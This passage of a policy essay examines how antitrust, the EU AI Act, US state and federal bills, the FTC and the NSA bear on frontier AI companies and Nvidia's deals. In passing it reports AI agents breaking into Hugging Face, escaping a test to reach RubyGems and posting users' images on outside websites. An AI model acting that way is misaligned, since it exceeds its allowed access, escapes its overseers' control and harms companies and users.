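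American companies must report most deals worth more than about $130 million and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials have concerns, they can send a "second request", a long demand for documents that extends the wait. To stop the deal, they must persuade a court, whereas the European Commission can prohibit a merger itself. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also use. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to undermine those rivals, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

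Abuse cases are harder to win than merger cases because officials have to prove what a company has done instead of predicting what it might do. In the United States, they must show that it excluded competitors by some means other than a better product. Charging a high price is not enough. European law does treat some excessive prices as abuse, but the Commission rarely brings such cases. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The US Justice Department can't impose fines in a civil monopoly case, but customers who were overcharged can sue for three times their loss.

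Market investigations are mainly a British tool. In 2009 the British authority ordered the airport company BAA to sell Gatwick and Stansted because common ownership of London's airports was weakening competition, although BAA had broken no law. The FTC can demand documents for a study, as it did for the partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, but it generally has to bring a case to change a company's conduct.

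### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Groq designs chips that run trained AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia announced it was licensing Groq's technology and hiring several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, though other reports put it at $20 billion. The Justice Department soon began investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

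It would be hard to prove that Nvidia's deal with Groq evaded merger law, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Merger law mostly concerns changes of control, and Groq still exists. Because Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, Groq can also license its technology to others. But a chip designer that has lost its founder and other leaders may no longer be much of a competitor.

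American officials have some legal basis for looking past the form of the deal. Federal rules require them to judge a transaction by its substance if the companies arranged it to avoid reporting. In a British precedent from 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, together with a licence, amounted to a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Even if the Justice Department showed that the Groq deal was a merger in substance, it would have to show harm to competition to undo it.

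Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to unwind the deal. The maximum fine for failing to report a merger is about $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year. A year of fines is roughly 0.1% of $17 billion, so a company that expected only a fine would have little reason to report the merger.

### The purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into that summer. Developers use its platform to share over 3 million open AI models. Nvidia will pay shareholders $11.9 billion and set aside up to $1 billion to retain employees.

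The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The concern is foreclosure, meaning that Nvidia could shut out rival chipmakers, even though the purchase itself would not increase its share of chip sales. Hugging Face also makes free software that helps models run on different companies' chips. If Nvidia delayed that software's support for AMD's chips, for example, new models would run first and best on Nvidia's chips.

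Nvidia would also have reasons not to do this. Developers can copy open models to another site, and Nvidia sells more chips when open models spread. It has promised to keep the platform open and continue supporting other companies' chips and clouds. That promise would be stronger in a court-approved settlement, because the department could go back to court if Nvidia broke it.

By 29 October the US Justice Department had neither challenged Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face nor announced a second request, as 方 (2026) reported in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. Second requests are usually confidential, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that none was issued. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

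### The longer investigation of Nvidia

The Justice Department's broader investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and its treatment of customers. The acquisitions include Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. The European Commission cleared the Run:ai deal without conditions in December 2024.

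The most serious question is how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. Officials are examining whether it offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. This would be a form of tying, in which a company uses its power over one product to sell another. Suppose a cloud company could buy equally good networking equipment from a competitor for $50 million less, but would then wait an extra year for Nvidia's chips. It might well pay Nvidia the extra $50 million, and the competitor would lose the sale despite having the better offer.

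Nvidia's market share would make its power over chips easy to show, but coercion is harder to establish. During a shortage Nvidia has to ration its chips, and it could argue that it favours customers who buy complete systems because they can put the chips to use sooner. Customers may also be reluctant to testify against a supplier they can't replace.

By late October none of the three inquiries had led to a lawsuit. French authorities are investigating Nvidia as well.

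The White House has shown little enthusiasm for AI competition cases. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a senior economic official, as saying that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now". Baasch pointed to at least five laboratories that build frontier models and keep overtaking one another. He describes the model market fairly, but competition there doesn't justify leaving the chip market alone, since those laboratories depend heavily on the same supplier.

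### Cloud computing in Britain and the European Union

In July 2025 the CMA finished a 21-month investigation of the British cloud market. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of customers' spending, and fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The inquiry group blamed technical differences between clouds, the fees that providers charge customers to move data out, and the terms on which Microsoft licensed its software for use on rival clouds.

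The group could have imposed remedies itself, but it recommended that the CMA consider using a newer power to give a company "strategic market status" and write rules for the company's conduct. The CMA must first complete another investigation, which can take nine months. This power may suit a changing market better because the CMA can revise the rules, but customers got no immediate relief from the first investigation.

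In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large digital platforms without requiring proof of abuse in each case. Neither service met the Act's automatic size thresholds, so the Commission had to examine their market position. The Commission aimed to finish in about twelve months. A new gatekeeper then has six months to comply, so even on that timetable the duties would not apply until spring 2027.

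A separate EU law, the Data Act, will ban charges for switching cloud providers from January 2027. It applies to small providers as well as dominant ones, so officials won't have to define a market or prove dominance.

### What the three tools miss

Large investments often fall outside merger review because the investor doesn't gain control. In March 2025 the CMA ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not acquired control. American law goes further and covers purchases of part of a company's shares. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23% stake in General Motors, which had helped du Pont win the carmaker's business. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27% in October 2025, which is not too small for American law to cover. But the government would need evidence that the stake was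 likely to harm competition, and Microsoft has since given up most of its exclusive rights.

Customers can also challenge the contracts that come with an investment. In October 2025, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that its exclusive cloud deal had restricted OpenAI's compute and raised subscription prices (Scarcella, 2025, *AI users sue Microsoft in antitrust class action over OpenAI deal*). The users could win damages for past harm without proving that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

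Court cases take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began, but by the end, competition from AI chatbots was one of the judge's reasons for choosing milder remedies than the government wanted. Delay can therefore prevent an unnecessary remedy, but a competitor that needed help in 2020 could have gone out of business while waiting.

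Companies can also grow without merging, and they don't need a competition authority's permission to spend $200 billion on building data centres. Reserving chips years in advance is usually lawful too. To win a case over buying up supplies in an American court, a plaintiff must prove that the buyer paid so much that it lost money, and that it was likely to recover the loss after driving rivals out.

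Some of the most dominant suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, are abroad. American law can apply to foreign companies whose conduct harms American customers, so jurisdiction is only part of the difficulty. ASML gained its monopoly by developing machines that others could not, and no court order could quickly create a second supplier. Competition law is even less useful against a foreign government, such as China's when it banned gallium exports to the United States.

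### The request for an exemption

Competition law also forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. In 2026 this rule conflicted with proposals to slow AI development. In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies then signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A developer that stops alone may lose customers to less cautious rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

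AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", suggesting that the companies wanted to protect their position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that sought more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of the industry took a similar view, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

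The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. Suppose four developers each plan to spend $5 billion on training a new model. If one cancels, it saves the money but may lose customers to the other three. If all four cancel together, each saves $5 billion and keeps its customers, who go on paying for older models, so the companies profit in the same way a cartel does.

However, a slowdown would protect the leaders' position only if it also held back their followers. If only the leaders stopped, other developers could catch up, which Anthropic gave as a reason why a badly designed pause could make everyone less safe. The accusation that the leaders are trying to shut out competitors is therefore stronger against a scheme that binds smaller companies on terms the leaders wrote.

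In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had already agreed to slow down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. These remarks are weak evidence of a completed agreement. Amodei's could equally mean that the companies were waiting for permission before coordinating, and Altman's could mean that OpenAI would act alone.

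### How companies could lawfully cooperate on safety

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm they do to it. Courts condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. An agreement to stop developing AI models looks a lot like a limit on output.

The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others stop work on similar models:

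- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If the companies sign a contract with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.
- If each company signs separately with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work.
- If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

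A pause needs commitments, checks and penalties to be credible, but these are also evidence of an agreement. Felstead (2026) makes this point in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and warns that companies might lose even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous work. The court held that the law does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the market. Companies that lost could have to pay triple damages, so few of their lawyers would want to test that theory.

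Sharing safety research is much less risky. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Even so, companies say that legal uncertainty holds them back. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation (training a model on a competitor's outputs) but not how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes antitrust fears as a central obstacle but acknowledges that rivalry may also limit cooperation. Companies may find it convenient to blame the law when they are also reluctant for commercial reasons.

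Lawyers and legislators have several ways to reduce the uncertainty.

| Route | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an existing law | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research, and a way to avoid triple damages | Requires a contract and excludes limits on output |
| Justice Department review letter | An advance indication of whether the department would challenge a plan | Often takes months |
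| New guidelines from the department and the FTC | General advice that officials can update | Don't bind states or private plaintiffs |
| A narrow exemption | Protection for listed kinds of safety work | Companies could misuse it |
| A legal duty to pause | No need for an agreement between companies | Congress must decide when a pause is necessary |

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for public comments on replacing them. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and Congress enacted an exemption in December 2015.

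A bipartisan bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would do something similar for AI. It lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons and a serious loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies could exchange information about these risks and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay, and in court they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The department could still ask a court to stop them. Supporters who gave input on the bill write in Just Security that they consider abuse highly unlikely.

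That seems optimistic for coordinated delays. A company that postpones a risky model also postpones the cost of running it, so a judge would struggle to tell whether safety was its only motive. Industries have misused safety rules before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit filled a fire safety association's meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and the Supreme Court later refused them antitrust immunity. The bill's protection for sharing information is easier to justify, because companies can warn one another about a dangerous flaw without agreeing on release dates.

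Specialists appear to prefer guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed an exemption, while many wanted guidance or quicker review letters. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so this is only a rough indication of legal opinion. One expert argued that it would be better to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs. Felstead likewise considers a legal duty to stop at specified danger thresholds the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. Under such a duty, companies would not need to agree on a pause among themselves, and Congress would decide which dangers justified one.

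## Binding rules on safety and disclosure

Congress has not enacted a duty to pause or any other general safety law for frontier AI, but the European Union and several American states do have general safety laws. These laws apply to developers based on what they build and where they do business, even if private investors paid for the data centres.

How much a law of this kind can achieve depends on what triggers it, what it requires, who verifies compliance and what the penalty is for a breach. The Joint Commitment signed at the White House sets out what companies should do but sets no penalty for failing to do it. A large fine is of little use if no official can inspect a company to find the breach.

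| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Who verifies | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation; for the largest models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
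| California's SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
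| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practice | Not misleading consumers or causing them unjustified harm | The FTC, through compulsory demands for evidence | Orders, and fines for breaking them |

The first three laws regulate companies that develop models, not those that own chips or buildings. Oracle can supply a whole campus without having to tell anyone what OpenAI trains there.

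### The EU AI Act

The AI Act uses the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous the model could be. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold for the EU's stricter duties but below the one in California's law.

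*AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists 10,000 registered business users as a second trigger for putting a model in the stricter group, but in the Act that number is only one of several criteria the Commission can use to move a smaller model there.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models in the stricter group must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

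The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For any company with more than €500 million in turnover, the limit is 3% of turnover, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or giving false information, whereas METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

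By the end of August the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers. It later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

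### The research exemption

A formal investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural loophole, because the duties to test models and report incidents apply only once a model is on the market. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation", which makes it hard to apply to something that nobody has yet sold.

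The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Andrš also argues that companies can't assume a model is exempt because it stays in-house. The Act's preamble gives this some support, since it exempts purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A research model that helps build the next commercial model might fail the first condition.

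The Commission's case is strongest when a company later sells the model, because the tests were then part of the product's development. The case is weaker for a model the company never meant to release, even if that model did much of the damage. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could challenge that interpretation in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine.

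Failures to report may be easier to prove. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. The AI Office can compare their conduct with the code.

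The Commission can take a model off the market, but that would do little about a model that was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a company can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators could restrict models' internet access until the company fixes the safety problem. That would deal more directly with how these models escaped.

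### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but legally requires them to follow what they publish. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This makes it harder for companies to abandon their promises quietly, as they could when those promises were voluntary.

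The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It is therefore clearer than the EU's Act about unreleased models.

But SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, an incident counts mainly if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report such an attack. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, at 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

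The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed was stronger than California's SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, and they removed the ban and cut the fines. The amended act still gives the state a specialist office that can write further rules, but neither state's law lets officials block a release.

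Illinois goes further on verification. According to Huxiu, its law covers model development and requires a yearly third-party audit. California counts any retraining towards its compute threshold, which makes it harder for developers to avoid the threshold by training a model in stages.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one.

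### The bills in Congress

The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override these state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with others on 23 July 2026. The bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, and its duties would increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors say uniform rules would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

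Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has pushed a bill to make government review of frontier models mandatory. A Republican objection blocked it on 29 September, the day the companies signed their voluntary commitment, and Warner has promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Mandatory review lets officials examine a model before its public release, but they can block the release only if the company also needs their approval.

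Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would also have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. By late September the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

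Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

| Proposal | Who would check models | How the government could stop one | Effect on state AI safety laws |
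|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluators who meet set requirements | Sponsors emphasise audits and reports, not prior approval | Overrides them |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not agreed | Block the release; the company could then sue | Overrides them |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the developer may pay | Persuade a federal court that catastrophe is imminent | Overrides them, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

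Anthropic took its $1 billion and 50-person thresholds from California's law, where they define the dangers a company must assess and plan for, but its draft uses them to limit when the government may act. If experts thought a model had a 10% chance of helping someone release a deadly virus within two years, that risk would clearly belong in a safety framework, but a court might well decide that the danger was not imminent.

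The plans also differ in who has to sue. Under the Senate negotiators' plan, the government could block a model first and defend its decision later. Under Anthropic's, the Commerce Department would have to win in court before blocking a model, so a dangerous one could stay in use during the case.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill would require the judge to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

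Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. The draft would also require evaluators to tell Commerce about an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that a government that could block any model on its own authority could punish a company for political reasons and call it safety. But a law could guard against this by letting officials suspend a model for a few weeks and then requiring them to justify the suspension in court. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

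Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Until then, the greater danger of a weak federal law is that it would remove the state rules and put little in their place.

### The FTC's existing powers

Federal officials can question AI companies under existing law. The FTC can act against any business practice that is deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

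The New York Times reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI providers, and would probably examine whether rogue agents had harmed consumers. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a possible example, OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had taken ChatGPT users' images from training data and posted them on outside websites at least 53 times. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News. Axios then reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

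The images could support a claim of unfairness. OpenAI might reply that users could have opted out of training on their data, but that defence is weak because few people would expect the setting to protect them from a rogue agent. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to treat as a consumer case because the direct victim was another company. However, the FTC does not have to show that it lost money itself, a requirement that is an obstacle for the advocacy groups suing in California.

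Deception law can also turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips a test, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive. But a company can reduce this risk by promising less. SB 53 avoids this problem for large developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It can obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years, and seek fines of about $53,000 for each later violation. An order could require regular outside assessments, as the agency's privacy orders have. The FTC was also expected to scrutinise METR, which had helped OpenAI investigate the attack on Hugging Face. If non-profits face legal costs for helping companies investigate accidents, fewer may agree to help.

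### Ball's private certifiers

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system of private certifiers instead:

1. The government authorises several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers.
2. A developer that wants to take part submits to one of them, which checks whether the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law ordinarily demands.
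3. A certified developer gains protection from tort claims, meaning lawsuits for compensation, over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, and the government can withdraw a certifier's authorisation if the certifier ignores violations.

Ball wants several certifiers so that they can try different methods. They would examine the whole company instead of individual models, because thresholds based on training compute go out of date quickly. Many early thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. A certifier could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

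Competition between certifiers could also lower standards, since developers would prefer the least demanding one. Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave top grades to risky mortgage securities whose sellers paid the agencies' fees. Ball's scheme protects against this better than Anthropic's draft, because the government would choose the certifiers and could remove them. But officials would need enough expertise to recognise a bad certifier, and Ball proposes the scheme partly because he doubts that government can keep up with AI.

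The protection from lawsuits also weakens a certified developer's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would prevent misuse that does $100 million of harm. A developer that had to compensate the victims would have good reason to buy it. A certified developer would buy it only if the certifier insisted, and if the certifier didn't, the victims would have no claim against the developer.

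Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers. No customer told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so a certified developer would remain liable for a similar attack. The proposal is therefore less generous to companies than it may first appear.

The other difficulty with Ball's scheme is that a careless company could stay out of it. The company would still face ordinary lawsuits, but how much these deter it depends on how courts treat harm caused by a developer's users, which is largely untested. The scheme would work better as an addition to a compulsory minimum such as SB 53 than as a replacement for one.

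### The NSA and cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). No statute required the companies to agree, and the government was not paying for the research.

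VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had themselves told the government about their progress. They had not broken widely used encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei writes that the administration asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company complied.

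Two news organisations independently reported that the NSA had asked for a pause. The NSA disputed this on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some encryption, but they announced no pause. Because the two reports were independent, a conversation about a pause probably took place, but it is uncertain whether it was a request or a discussion of options.

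If the reports are right, the NSA had considerable influence, but mostly because the companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Neither company would want to be blamed for a method of breaking into banks. The government also has plenty of unrelated leverage over companies that want defence contracts, federal land or approval for a merger. It would have less success asking a company to give up a profitable product, or persuading a foreign developer that wanted nothing from Washington.

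The NSA has tried persuasion before. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that publishing cryptography papers might break export law, but academics kept publishing. In 1980 the National Science Foundation declined to fund part of computer scientist Leonard Adleman's research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. After researchers protested, the two sides agreed on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. Officials could put pressure on Adleman through his public funding, which they could not have done with a privately funded researcher.

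American law allows compulsory secrecy in some fields. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. No equivalent law covers a mathematical discovery about encryption, although the government can keep a patent application secret and restrict some exports of unpublished technology.

The cryptography request may be part of a wider practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei considers this sensible, and the NSA has expertise that few other agencies can match. But the public can't find out why officials reject a model, or whether they treat rival companies alike. Companies can appeal European Commission fines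 in court, but if a company quietly withdraws a model at the NSA's request, there may be no decision for a judge to review. Anthropic's draft bill would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, but it could not stop a company from agreeing to an informal request.

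## Duties to serve all customers and to pay for electricity supply

Safety laws can restrict which models an AI company releases, but they don't oblige it to sell to anyone. Under utility regulation, the owner of an electricity network keeps its property and earns a profit, but it must serve every customer in its area at prices a regulator has approved.

The usual justification is that customers have no alternative. American regulators generally let an electricity company collect enough money each year to cover its costs and a fair return for investors:

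allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × value of assets)

A company with $10 billion of assets and an allowed return of 7% can collect $700 million a year for its investors on top of its costs. The regulator then decides how much of the total each group of customers pays. A non-discrimination duty requires the company to serve comparable customers on comparable terms. A steel mill may pay less per unit than a house because each unit costs less to supply, but two similar mills should pay the same.

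### The railway precedent

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in his essay for Brookings that AI infrastructure built with public support should carry similar duties. The argument rests on the history of American railways:

1. In the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, Congress gave railway companies alternating one-mile sections of public land along their routes. The land became more valuable once trains arrived, and the companies sold it to settlers and speculators.
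2. The government also lent the companies money for 30 years at low interest. The companies then borrowed from private investors against the same assets.
3. In return, the government obtained low rates for its own freight and passengers, but it secured nothing similar for the public.
4. In towns with only one railway, the companies charged as much as customers could bear. A short trip from such a town to Chicago could cost twice as much per unit of weight as a longer trip on a route with competing lines.
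5. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and banned "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage".

Even then the commission was weak. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates, and Congress gave it the power to set maximum rates only in 1906, 44 years after the Pacific Railway Act.

Wheeler concludes that the government should set conditions when it gives the support, not decades later. He also wants open links to the models and a way for customers to move their data between providers.

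He is right about the timing, but the railways' duty depended less on public support than he suggests. Companies built most American railways without federal land grants, and the 1887 law applied to those railways too. Congress was responding to the railways' power over their customers, regardless of who had paid for the track. By the same reasoning, an AI company that had received no public money could have a duty to treat its customers fairly, while a subsidised company with many competitors might not need one. Public support still gives officials a practical advantage, because a state that offers tax relief to a data centre can attach a condition without creating a new regulator.

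### Neutral Inference

Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Besanson, whose model of foreclosure describes when a supplier gains by giving its rivals worse service, has proposed a remedy with Marcelo Celani called Neutral Inference. It would impose three duties on a supplier:

- Equal service quality: the supplier's own products get no faster or more reliable service than comparable outside customers do, unless cost or risk explains the difference.
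- Disclosure of routing: when a model chooses an outside tool or service for a user, the supplier records the options, the choice and any commercial deal that influenced it.
- Non-discriminatory terms: similar buyers get similar terms, with a quick way to settle disputes.

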